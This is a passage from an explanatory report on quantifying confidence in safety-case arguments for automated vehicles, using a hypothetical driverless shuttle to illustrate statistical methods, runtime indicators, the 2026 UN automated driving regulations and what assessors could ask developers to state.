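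The probability of the claim depends on the assessor's prior confidence as well as on the evidence. After the track test, an assessor who was 50% sure of the claim beforehand should be 70% sure, and one who was 90% sure should be 96% sure. Most of the second assessor's confidence was there before the test, so the 96% doesn't show that the evidence is strong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures to decide whether evidence is good enough to enter the argument, and consider the probability of the claim only afterwards.

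Their analysis also explains why varied evidence raises confidence more than repeated evidence. Suppose the assessor is 70% sure the shuttle is good after the first track test, and the developer repeats the test on the same bright track. If a poor shuttle that passed once has a 90% chance of passing again, and a good one 98%, a second pass raises the assessor's confidence to 72%. If the developer instead tests on an unlit street, where a poor shuttle has a 40% chance of passing and a good one 95%, a pass raises it to 85%.

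Sceptics who doubt that people can estimate such probabilities often cite an experiment about a fictional woman called Linda. Most people who are told that she was a politically active student think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. Bloomfield and Rushby cite research suggesting that people are judging how well the description supports each statement, which is what a confirmation measure quantifies. But when people judge this way, evidence for half of a combined claim can make the whole claim look well supported. For example, a track test on dry asphalt supports the claim that the shuttle detects people in dark clothing, but not that it also stops in time on wet leaves. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require support for each part of a combined claim.

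### Adding up doubts

The conclusion of a valid argument can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the doubt in the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts in the premises. Ten premises, each with 1% doubt, therefore leave at most 10% doubt in the conclusion, whether or not the premises are independent. If they are independent, all ten are true with probability 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so assuming independence lowers the limit only from 10% to 9.6%.

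The shuttle's argument from tests to service had six side claims. If an assessor has 1% doubt about each, and conservative Bayesian inference leaves another 1% of doubt about the failure rate itself, the total doubt is at most 7%. With 5% doubt about each side claim, the limit rises to 31%. The "95% confidence" from the rule of three cannot be used in this sum because it is not the probability that the claim is true. The sum also depends on the premise that nothing else matters, and nobody has a good way to quantify doubt about that premise.

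The sum grows quickly as an argument gets longer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied the calculation to a fragment with only seven components and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% in each. With 200 premises doubted at 1% each, the limit is 200%, which is uninformative because doubt cannot exceed 100%.

In a note added in August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending this sum, and the version that multiplies confidences, for general use. Both ignore the reason why a claim has several subclaims. A developer who deleted a line of evidence could even raise the result, because its doubt would disappear from the sum. Their replacement, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, set out, uses a different calculation for each reason:

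- *Independent evidence for the same claim.* The doubts are multiplied together. If testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%.
- *Subclaims about separate parts.* The result is a weighted average. If three groups of hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in their control is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average is 90.5%.
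- *A chain in which every link must hold.* The doubts still add up, as when a company has to detect a dangerous AI function and then take it out of service within a week.

Each result is then multiplied by the confidence in the side claim. In the first example, 90% confidence that the two kinds of evidence are independent and sufficient reduces the total from 99.5% to 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which is odd, because more evidence for a claim should not make it less credible.

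### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. *Subjective logic* keeps these cases apart by dividing an opinion about a claim into three parts that add up to 1. *Belief* is the part that supports the claim, *disbelief* is the part that counts against it, and *uncertainty* is the part that the evidence leaves open. With r observations in favour and s against, the usual formulas are:

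- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Uncertainty is 1 with no observations and 0.002 with 500 observations for and 500 against. To get a single probability, an analyst adds a share of the uncertainty, usually half, to the belief, which gives 50% in both cases.

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, apply this to a neural network that recognises construction signs so that a motorway pilot can hand control back to the driver. In tests, the network recognised 500 signs and missed 10. The argument assumes that the camera works properly and the weather is within specified limits. They had no measurements to support this assumption, so they judged it "very likely true with high confidence" and converted the phrase into numbers. They also asked whether the system would stay safe if the assumptions failed,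 for example by noticing the failure and switching itself off. They entered complete uncertainty for this because they had no information about it.

| Opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The network recognises the signs if the assumptions hold | 0.977 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.98 |
| The assumptions hold | 0.874 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.91 |
| The system stays safe if they fail | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
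| Result: the system meets its safety requirement | 0.890 | 0.018 | 0.092 | 0.98 |

They also give a cautious lower bound of 0.896 for the result. The expected value of 0.98 looks too high. Under ordinary probability, the case where the assumptions hold contributes 0.911 × 0.979 and the case where they fail contributes 0.089 × 0.5, for a total of 0.94, which leaves 6% doubt rather than 2%. Adding half of the result's uncertainty to its belief also gives 0.94. Reaching 0.98 would require counting nearly all the uncertainty in the system's favour, and that would need to be justified separately.

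The structure is more useful than the final figure because, to use it, the developer has to say what happens when an assumption fails. If the developer could show that the system would stay safe in 95% of such cases, the total would rise from 0.94 to 0.98. A check that keeps the shuttle at its stop when a lens is dirty is valuable for this reason.

The example also shows how easily a frequency can be mistaken for a degree of belief. The subclaim is that the network correctly classifies each image of a construction sign. Ten missed signs refute that claim, yet the calculation assigns it a belief of 0.977. The data would fit a different claim, such as the network recognising at least 96% of such images.

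In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend the approach from single steps to whole arguments. They give each link from a premise to a conclusion two opinions, one for the case where the premise is true and one for the case where it is false. The analyst must also declare whether pieces of evidence share information. Suppose two reports each describe 30 successful braking tests, so that each alone leaves an uncertainty of 2/32, or 0.063. Together they leave 2/62, or 0.032, if they cover different tests, but still 0.063 if they cover the same ones. An analyst who missed the overlap would nearly halve the uncertainty without any new evidence.

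### Do the calculated figures deserve trust?

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, collected 12 published methods, including several that use belief and uncertainty. They reproduced the published examples where they could and changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. Nine methods gave implausible results. The other three had no worked example suitable for the test, so they were not tested.

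Graydon and Holloway found that one method gave a score of 0.801 to an argument covering 21 hazards. When they replaced the good evidence about one hazard with very bad evidence, the score fell only to 0.765. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, it fell to 0.079. In another method, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. A developer using that method could therefore be fairly confident that its shuttle was safe even with almost no confidence that its hazard list was complete.

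A third method scored the trustworthiness of a hazard log using questions such as whether there was information on staff competence. This question gives credit for having the information regardless of what it shows, so the score could be very high even if the records showed that the two engineers involved had a history of incompetence.

Supporters had little evidence that their methods worked. One team had compared its method with the judgements of 31 students, but had used the same data to tune the method. Another had asked 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on the figures these methods produce to release a critical system until researchers had validated them.

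Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods failed because they combined two tasks, checking whether an argument is sound and measuring how strong it is. Their new method checks soundness first and measures strength only if the argument passes. They say that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. The soundness check prevents a bad result from being masked, because an unsupported subclaim leaves the whole claim unsupported and no average is calculated. Without that check, the average could still hide the problem. In their example with three groups of hazards, if confidence in the smallest group fell from 80% to zero, the average would drop only from 90.5% to 82.5%.

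They also defend numbers as a remedy for vague phrases such as "fair chance", which planners read in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. They accept that numbers can mislead too, citing the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on risk estimates that understated what the engineers did not know. They recommend using the calculation to compare arguments and find the parts that most need work, and they attach little significance to the absolute values.

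*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tries to make the inputs less subjective by using language models to simulate a panel of experts who estimate each probability. The paper presents this as reproducible and more transparent than human judgement. But reproducibility is a weak test because, as Graydon and Holloway remark, a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable. They also want evidence that different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The link to accidents will be hard to show, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

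For now, a figure such as 93% should not determine whether the shuttle enters service. The developer can still use the calculation to see which doubt contributes most, and an assessor can use it to test how much the conclusion depends on a generous estimate.

### Stating residual doubts in words

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, prefer to do without the numbers. A probability does not reveal how somebody arrived at it, and it may suggest more precision than the knowledge behind it can support. Their method labels every claim at the bottom of the argument true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires four things:

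- The evidence points consistently in one direction, and somebody has looked for counter-evidence.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- The source is trusted and has no conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified the evidence.
- The method is a recognised one, correctly applied, or independent experts have approved it.

Developers who lack strong knowledge may still treat a claim as an assumption if they can enforce it or detect when it stops being true. If a side claim is false or uncertain, the claim above it becomes uncertain.

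Their example is a program that finds cracks in photographs as well as human experts do. The experts looked at the same photographs, and they might find more cracks if they inspected the structure itself. This doubt is unresolved, so the claim that the program matches a physical inspection is uncertain. The doubt about the shuttle's attendant would have the same effect.

Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases. Its main limitation is that it gives the same verdict for one open doubt as for twenty. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a way to rank the doubts that a developer proposes to accept. They assess the risk of each doubt by combining the likelihood that accepting it is a mistake with the worst consequences of that mistake. A *significant* doubt has a risk above the threshold for concern, so the developer cannot accept it. A *minor* doubt is below the threshold,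 but many together might exceed it. A set of minor doubts is *manageable* if their number and combined risk stay below the threshold, and doubts are *negligible* if they are trivial even in large numbers.

Suppose each minor doubt about the shuttle could add at most one failure in a million encounters. Ten of them would use up a tenth of the allowance of 1 in 10,000, and 100 would use up all of it, so the developer has to keep count of these doubts. The doubt about the attendant is significant, because less careful pedestrians could double the failure rate.

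The wording also matters. An assessor can see what evidence is missing and what to test next from "The shuttle has met only four people in wheelchairs after dark, and yielded to all of them", but not from "Confidence: 93%".

### Safety performance indicators

A doubt that was minor at approval can grow once the shuttle is in service. UL 4600 introduced *safety performance indicators* for autonomous vehicles to detect this. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain that each indicator is a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. Punctuality, for example, is not a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

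*Lagging* indicators count harm or failures that have already happened. *Leading* indicators give warning beforehand. The shuttle might have these:

| Claim | Indicator | Kind | Trigger for a review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shuttle fails to yield in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters | Failures to yield, confirmed on video | Lagging | Any failure |
| People step out suddenly in at most 10% of encounters | Share of encounters with a sudden step | Leading | More than 10% over a week |
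| New kinds of encounter make up at most 0.02% of the total | New kinds logged each month | Leading | Five or more in a month |
| The shuttle stays at its stop if a lens is dirty | Dirty lenses found by staff that the check had missed | Leading | Any missed lens |

At 200 encounters a day, the limit for new kinds works out to 1.2 a month. At that rate, five or more would appear by chance in fewer than one month in 100.

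Leading indicators can reveal a change sooner than failure counts. If the failure rate doubled from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, the shuttle would fail every 25 days instead of every 50, and it would take many months to be sure of the difference. If sudden steps rose from 5% of encounters to 12%, the log would contain about 24 a day instead of 10, which staff would notice within a week. But this warning is only as good as the reasoning that connects sudden steps to failures. A software fault unrelated to sudden steps would leave the indicator unchanged.

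Apart from any legal duty to report, the developer has to decide which signals should lead it to reopen the argument. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting on a fall in confidence only if it persists for a set period or number of observations, so that staff do not keep reversing their decisions. This suits a noisy measure such as the share of sudden steps, but it would be wrong for a failure to yield. A shuttle that met its engineering goal of 1 failure in a million encounters would have only a 1% chance of any failure in its first 50 days, while one with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have a 63% chance. By the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, any failure in that time has a weight of about −0.97 against the claim that the shuttle meets its goal, when the alternative is the higher rate.

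Some reviews should follow events rather than measurements. These events include a new software release, a diverted route, or a crash elsewhere that raises a doubt nobody had considered. Herd and Heinemann propose increasing an opinion's uncertainty over time when no new evidence arrives, so that old results gradually count for less.

### Revising confidence at run time

Herd and Heinemann's main proposal is to revise the opinions in a safety case automatically while the system operates. They demonstrate it on a network that detects traffic cones at construction sites. Before deployment the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim that it performs well. (They then add some uncertainty, because the test data may be flawed.)

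In operation, a monitor examines the camera images in groups of ten. An image counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The method turns each group into an opinion and uses it to update the claim. It first adds the new observations to the old ones. Then, if there were violations, it moves part of the belief into disbelief as a penalty.

The penalty deliberately departs from Bayesian updating. Suppose two images in a group of ten are violations. Bayesian updating would add eight successes and two failures to the original 2,440 results, leaving the belief almost unchanged at 0.955. The disbelief for this group is 2/12, or a sixth. If the penalty removes a sixth of the belief, the belief falls to 0.80. Ignoring the uncertainty added at the start, the belief would return to 0.955 only after about 8,700 more images with no violations.

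A rule like this gets attention quickly, as intended, but the result is no longer an ordinary probability and works more like an alarm level. The size of the penalty reflects how cautious the designers want to be, and an assessor should ask them to justify it.

Herd and Heinemann evaluated the method only in a driving simulator. In one scenario the network missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others. Belief in the claim dropped and then slowly recovered. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time stretch left some uncertainty because it supplied too few images. The rule behaved as they intended, but they did not test whether a fall in belief predicts accidents, or whether the method gives better warnings than a simple count of violations.

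The method also assumes that the groups of images are independent. But an hour of driving past one construction site could produce thousands of images of the same cones and remove most of the calculated uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann leave this problem and the choice of thresholds to future work.

Violations are also harder to detect on the road than in the simulator, which has the position of every cone. If a shuttle failed to detect a pedestrian, its own log would record no violation. The developer would need an independent source, such as a second type of sensor or staff who review a random sample of the video, including stretches in which the shuttle detected nobody.

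## What should an assessor expect the developer to state?

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two closely matched sets of rules on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in a 1958 agreement, where an authority usually approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a 1998 agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

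Neither set of rules binds the shuttle's developer yet. Under the United Nations notice described earlier, states can object to Regulation No. 185 until the end of January 2027. States in the 1998 agreement must first adopt a global regulation into national law, in whole or in part, and NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a state can decline if it gives its reasons in writing. The rules still show what assessors may soon be entitled to ask for.

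### What the UN rules require

The rules contain few fixed pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, says the draft has no single "bright-line performance metric". Session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, record a co-chair of the drafting group telling the World Forum in March that both drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods.

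In its comments on the January draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, describes a safety case as a description of the system, a safety concept, and an argument made up of claims, arguments and evidence. An independent reviewer must also examine the case. The Alliance objects that the draft does not specify whether this reviewer can work for the manufacturer, what qualifications they need, or who is responsible if they approve a case and a safety problem then emerges.

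Paragraph 7.3.2.14 of Regulation No. 185, which appears in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, requires the manufacturer to explain in the safety concept how it selected scenarios to cover the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" that its system will meet. Of the provisions described here, this one comes closest to addressing completeness, because the manufacturer has to explain how it chose the situations as well as how the vehicle performed in them.

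Other provisions cover test quality. According to UN News (2026), test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. A proposed amendment of 10 June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. If the shuttle's simulator had matched the test track at dusk but never in heavy rain, the developer would have to document that.

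The authority then assesses the safety case and can run its own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an assessor might choose these tests based on the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. An assessor who reads that the shuttle stops for people lying in the road could ask to see it do so.

After approval, the manufacturer has to report what happens in service. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) describes three tiers in the draft: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. A manufacturer may have to report a problem before anyone gets hurt, because under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a performance issue can count as an unreasonable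 risk if it affects the system's ability to drive within its declared domain and goes beyond expected variability. This might apply if low sun made the shuttle detect pedestrians much later than its safety case predicts.

In a paper of 30 September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. An assessor who uses only the assessment section could therefore miss something the manufacturer must do.

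### The draft guidance

A separate guidance and interpretation document will explain how to apply the two regulations, but it is still a draft. The working party on automated vehicles asked for the September 2026 revision to go to the World Forum for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

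The guidance will not add obligations. Under one proposal for its introduction, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the examples are neither exhaustive nor compulsory, and assessors should judge each safety case on its own merits. Another proposal, also on GlobalAutoRegs, covers the requirement that a vehicle be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply this standard, and no approach is presumed better than the others. They may compare the vehicle with a model of a driver or look at its behaviour directly, and they should take care in selecting and interpreting any data about human drivers.

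The shuttle's developer would have to explain where "1 in 10,000 encounters" came from. An answer based on how often human drivers fail to yield on the same route would be stronger than one based on national figures, but someone would have to film and count those failures first.

A new drafting group will continue work on the rules. It first meets in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with the safety case among its topics, and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, called the two regulations the beginning of an evolving framework and warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

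### How other rules and guides compare

The European Union has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. According to their introductory text on EUR-Lex, these systems are so complex that performance requirements and tests need to be supplemented with documentation from the manufacturer showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios" and throughout its lifetime. What this documentation shows therefore depends heavily on which scenarios are considered relevant.

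The French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, DGITM (2023), says a scenario may be chosen because it represents a whole family of scenarios, is rare but very dangerous, is common to many places, or is a standard exercise in driving lessons. The directorate then asks how a small set of scenarios chosen this way can fit with a numerical safety target that covers all events. This is the problem of generalisation from tests, though the directorate does not use that name. Passing 50 scenarios chosen for their danger does not by itself establish the shuttle's failure rate in service.

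UL 4600's definition of a safety case doesn't specify what kind of reasoning to use. SACE, the University of York's method for autonomous systems in complex environments, gives developers more help. It combines ready-made argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence each pattern needs, so developers build the safety case alongside the system.

The proposal by HORIBA MIRA (2023) is for low-speed automated vehicles, which would include the shuttle. Its safety case report contains evidence about the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the management system. The report must also contain an argument that explains how this evidence is "sufficiently complete and comprehensive" to support the safety claims, so a list of passed tests would not be enough.

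| Rules or guide | What the developer provides | How far it addresses inductive reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Claims, arguments and evidence, with an account of how it selected scenarios | Indirectly, through scenario selection and the credibility of tests |
| EU rules | Documentation showing no unreasonable risk in relevant scenarios | Indirectly, through the choice of scenarios |
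| UL 4600 | A compelling, comprehensible and valid argument with evidence | Its definition of a safety case does not mention it; its performance indicators check claims in service |
| SACE | A safety case built from patterns, with evidence for each | Hawkins's separate guide from York addresses it explicitly |
| HORIBA MIRA's proposal | A report that explains why the evidence is complete enough | It asks for the explanation without distinguishing kinds of step |

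The most explicit request, in the 2026 paper on safety cases for AI systems discussed earlier, is for developers to declare the kind of reasoning behind each claim. The paper is a research proposal, so an assessor cannot enforce this request.

Zenzic, a British body that coordinates work on self-driving vehicles, published a guide for people who review safety case reports for trials (Zenzic, 2021). Zenzic disclaims liability if anyone relies on the guide in another context. This warning is sensible because the argument for a trial may depend on a safety driver who can take over, so a reviewer may never have to decide how far the results apply to a vehicle without one.

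National rules will add to this list. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). In the United States, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on safety cases.

### A statement of reasoning

An assessor could ask for a short document, separate from the full safety case, in which the developer explains how the evidence leads to the conclusion. No regulator requires the statement below in this form. It combines the rules and guides above with the methods for finding and weighing doubts described earlier, and has seven parts:

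- *Inductive steps.* The developer lists every important step whose premises could be true and its conclusion false, and explains why the step is not deductive. If a single AI model performs the whole driving task, the developer usually cannot argue separately about how it perceives and how it decides, so more of the case will depend on generalisation from tests. Japan has proposed considering specific UN requirements for such systems, partly because investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash.
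- *Population.* This is the full set of situations that the claim covers, with an estimate of how often each main kind occurs. The operational design domain gives the limits but not the frequencies. If the vehicle can ask a remote assistant for help, the population includes the times when nobody answers.
- *Side claims.* The developer gives the evidence for each one, or says that there isn't any.
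- *Lists.* The developer explains who searched for hazards and situations, by what methods, what the last search found, and why the search ended. It also gives the date on which it chose the stopping rule, because a rule chosen afterwards can justify any result.
- *Doubts.* The developer records which doubts people raised, how it answered them, and which ones it accepted. Each accepted doubt needs the name of the person who accepted it.
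- *Confidence.* Any percentage needs an explanation of what it measures and which assumptions went into it.
- *Reopening.* The developer specifies which events or measurements in service would make it reconsider the argument, and what happens to the vehicles in the meantime.

The last part needs indicators that give useful warning. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on two candidates, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, using records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, they would rank the crash as more dangerous 88.3% and 83.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the records come from people driving ordinary cars. A developer who used the same indicators for a driverless shuttle would need evidence that they also warn of the shuttle's failures, most of which would involve people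 on foot.

### Two statements for the shuttle

Suppose the developer has learned from the problems described earlier and run a longer test campaign, with 75,000 encounters and no failures. It could describe the results like this:

> In 75,000 pedestrian encounters, the shuttle never failed to yield. The developer used recognised methods to identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards and has dealt with each of them. The developer is more than 95% confident that the shuttle is safe and will continue to monitor its performance in service.

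Every sentence might be true, and an assessor would still not know whether the evidence supports the claim. A better statement about the same campaign would be:

> *Inductive steps.* The claim is that software version 4.2 will fail to yield in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. Two steps are inductive: from 75,000 clean encounters to a limit on the failure rate in tests, and from tests to service. *Population.* The claim covers all encounters on the route between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., except in snow, during the first year of service. Counts along the route show that 20% happen after dark. *Side claims.* The tests took 375 days, and 15,000 of the encounters were after dark. All the test encounters took place on the route with version 4.2. The failure rate in service should be at most twice the rate in tests, because the most likely cause of failure is people stepping out suddenly, which happened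 in 5% of test encounters and in 6% of 3,000 encounters after six months with the attendant hidden. *Lists.* Two teams searched for hazards separately. The developer decided before the tests to continue until new kinds of encounter made up no more than 0.02% of the total. At the end, 15 kinds had occurred once and 8 had occurred twice. People from outside the company then invented 60 unfamiliar encounters for the test track, and the shuttle yielded in all of them. *Doubts.* Reviewers raised 31 doubts. Evidence removed 24 and changes to the shuttle removed two. The safety director accepted the other five, judging that each could add at most one failure in a million encounters. One of these is that the shuttle has met only four people in wheelchairs after dark. *Confidence.* At 95% confidence, the failure rate in tests is below 0.4 in 10,000. Doubling this for service gives 0.8. New kinds of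 encounter add 0.1 and the accepted doubts add 0.05, for a total of 0.95 in 10,000. *Reopening.* The service stops after any failure to yield. The developer reviews the argument if people step out suddenly in more than 10% of encounters in a week, if five new kinds of encounter appear in a month, or before any software change.

The figure of 0.1 for new kinds is their share of encounters, 0.02%, multiplied by the 5% limit from 60 clean trials.

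### The assessor's questions

An assessor would put different questions to the two statements:

| Part | Question about the first statement | Question about the second statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inductive steps | How do clean tests lead to the conclusion that the shuttle is safe? | Isn't the step from the logs to "no failures" inductive as well? |
| Population | Which streets, hours and weather does "safe" cover? | Is 20% after dark an average for the year, and what is the figure in December? |
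| Side claims | How many encounters were at night, and with which software? | If failures have some other cause than sudden steps, why would the rate at most double? |
| Lists | Who searched for hazards, and why did they stop? | Who decided what counts as a new kind, and did they know the results? |
| Doubts | Did anyone raise a doubt? | Why can the doubt about wheelchairs add only one failure in a million? |
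| Confidence | What does the 95% measure? | How uncertain is the 0.02%? |
| Reopening | What result would stop the service? | Who looks for failures that the shuttle's own log has missed? |

Most of the questions about the first statement are requests for missing information, which the developer has to supply before any assessment can begin. The questions about the second statement can show that the developer is wrong, and two of them do.

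The shuttle met four wheelchair users after dark in 75,000 encounters, or about 53 per million. If it failed to yield to one in ten of them, that would add about five failures per million encounters, five times what the safety director assumed. Four successes are too few to rule this out. About 160 trials with a wheelchair on a dark test track, all without a failure, would lower the upper limit on these failures to one per million encounters, if the trials were realistic.

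Even then, the failure rate for wheelchair users after dark could be almost 2%, nearly 190 times the target for pedestrians as a whole. This would be hard to see in the total because so few people bear the risk. Whatever the total, the assessor could reasonably ask for a separate claim about wheelchair users, supported by many more trials.

The answer about the 0.02% is also unfavourable. With 15 kinds seen once and 8 seen twice, the large-sample formula used earlier gives an upper limit of about 0.035% for the share of new kinds. New kinds could then add 0.17 in 10,000 instead of 0.1, bringing the total to 1.02, just over the target. If the shuttle yielded in another 15 unfamiliar encounters on the track, the limit on its failure rate in such encounters would fall from 5% to 4%, and the total to 0.99.

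The developer should not describe that total as having 95% confidence either, because it depends on several statistical limits, each of which can be wrong. A method that sets two separate 95% limits guarantees only that both will be right at least 90% of the time.

A developer might conclude that the first statement is safer to write, because the second gave the assessor much more to criticise. The assessor can remove this incentive by treating a missing answer as an unresolved doubt that leaves the top claim unsupported. Nobody can tell how many problems the first developer has, whereas the second has two that it could work on within weeks.

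### No agreed amount of evidence

None of this settles how much evidence is enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft global regulation requires manufacturers to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations but gives no guidance on how many scenarios are sufficient or how to measure foreseeability. It argues this creates an "infinite test space". It also says the draft has no benchmark for sufficient validation and no way to measure a competent and careful driver.

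The Alliance's members would benefit from narrower duties, but the disagreement between two statistical methods over foreseeable braking, described earlier, supports the complaint.

Assessors would do better to require a stopping rule that the developer chooses and justifies before testing, and that the results could fail to meet. A fixed number of scenarios would be a poor requirement because a developer could reach it by splitting one scenario into many. The Alliance itself recommends objective, scenario-based measures and acceptance criteria, which could work for common situations with plenty of data, such as a vehicle cutting in.

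Without common criteria, two assessors may reach opposite verdicts on the same vehicle. This matters particularly under the 1958 agreement, because states recognise each other's approvals, so a developer could look for the most lenient authority. A workshop on implementing the rules, which first met on 15 October 2026, lets authorities compare interpretations. They could also have several authorities assess the same safety case separately, then publish how much their verdicts differed.

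### Reliance on the developer's data

An assessor usually sees only what the developer has recorded and chosen to submit. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". It wants incident reports to include the distance driven, because a crash count means little without it. It also wants them to state whether the vehicle was outside its domain and whether anyone was assisting it remotely.

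The Alliance replies that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth proposed in the draft, and that a review before deployment would delay technology that could save lives. It prefers document audits, with regulators concentrating on what happens after deployment. The lack of capacity is a better reason to train assessors than to skip the review, because skipping it would expose the first people who encounter the vehicle to any risks that assessors might have found.

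Confirmatory tests only partly solve the problem. A shuttle that fails once in 1,000 encounters, ten times the permitted rate, would have a 95% chance of passing all 50 tests. An authority cannot realistically repeat 75,000 encounters, so it should use its tests to check specific claims, such as the distance at which the shuttle detects a dark coat at dusk.

Checking the developer's records takes less work. If the shuttle's software had misjudged 1% of encounters, an assessor who watched 300 randomly chosen recordings would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. But if three failures to yield were missing from the log, the same sample would have only about a 1% chance of including any of them. Those three failures would raise the upper limit on the failure rate in tests from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 9,700. The assessor should therefore choose some recordings deliberately, starting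 with every occasion when the attendant braked. This requires access to the raw recordings as well as the developer's summary.

The draft global regulation requires vehicles to carry a recorder for safety-relevant data (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The recorder gives assessors a second source, but it isn't independent if it relies on the vehicle's own sensors.

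Suppliers can make information harder to get. In October 2026 the United Kingdom considered whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every type of vehicle, but the supplier might withhold information from the vehicle's manufacturer, and legal responsibility could become unclear. A shuttle company that bought its driving system would have difficulty completing a statement of reasoning without the supplier's test records.

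The law can also discourage candour. The Alliance points out that American courts give the parties in a lawsuit wide access to each other's documents, and asks for protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions. If a developer writes "we accepted this doubt", that sentence may be used against it in a lawsuit after a crash. Its lawyers may therefore prefer vague wording, which is a serious obstacle to a statement that lists accepted doubts.

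Full protection would also have a drawback, since an injured pedestrian may need to prove that the company knew about a danger. One compromise would protect records of doubts that the developer reported to the assessor before approval, and leave records of unreported doubts open to discovery. This would give developers a legal reason to disclose their doubts. In either case, courts could still obtain facts such as test results and crash data.

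### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases improve safety. Offshore accidents fell steeply after Britain required them, but other things also changed after Piper Alpha, and the Nimrod aircraft crashed despite having a long safety case. The Alliance similarly objects that the UN rules on safety management regulate a process that depends on the people who carry it out, and do not set a minimum level of performance.

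Defenders of safety cases can answer that the Nimrod safety case was badly done and that a good one would have revealed the danger. This is probably true of the Nimrod, but as a general defence it has the same flaw as fly-fix-fly. If every accident shows only that a particular safety case was bad, no accident can count against the method. Defenders would have to define a good safety case in terms that an assessor can check before anything goes wrong.

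A better reply is to compare safety cases with the alternatives. A fixed set of pass/fail tests gives a clear minimum, but developers will design for those tests, and vehicles will meet situations on the road that no test covers. Waiting for crashes and then recalling vehicles gives strong evidence, but only after the public has been exposed to the harm. Consumer Reports would combine the approaches, adding safety cases to the existing vehicle safety standards, which manufacturers would still have to meet. This seems the most sensible policy while there is so little evidence, because the fixed standards still protect people if the safety case turns out to be worthless.

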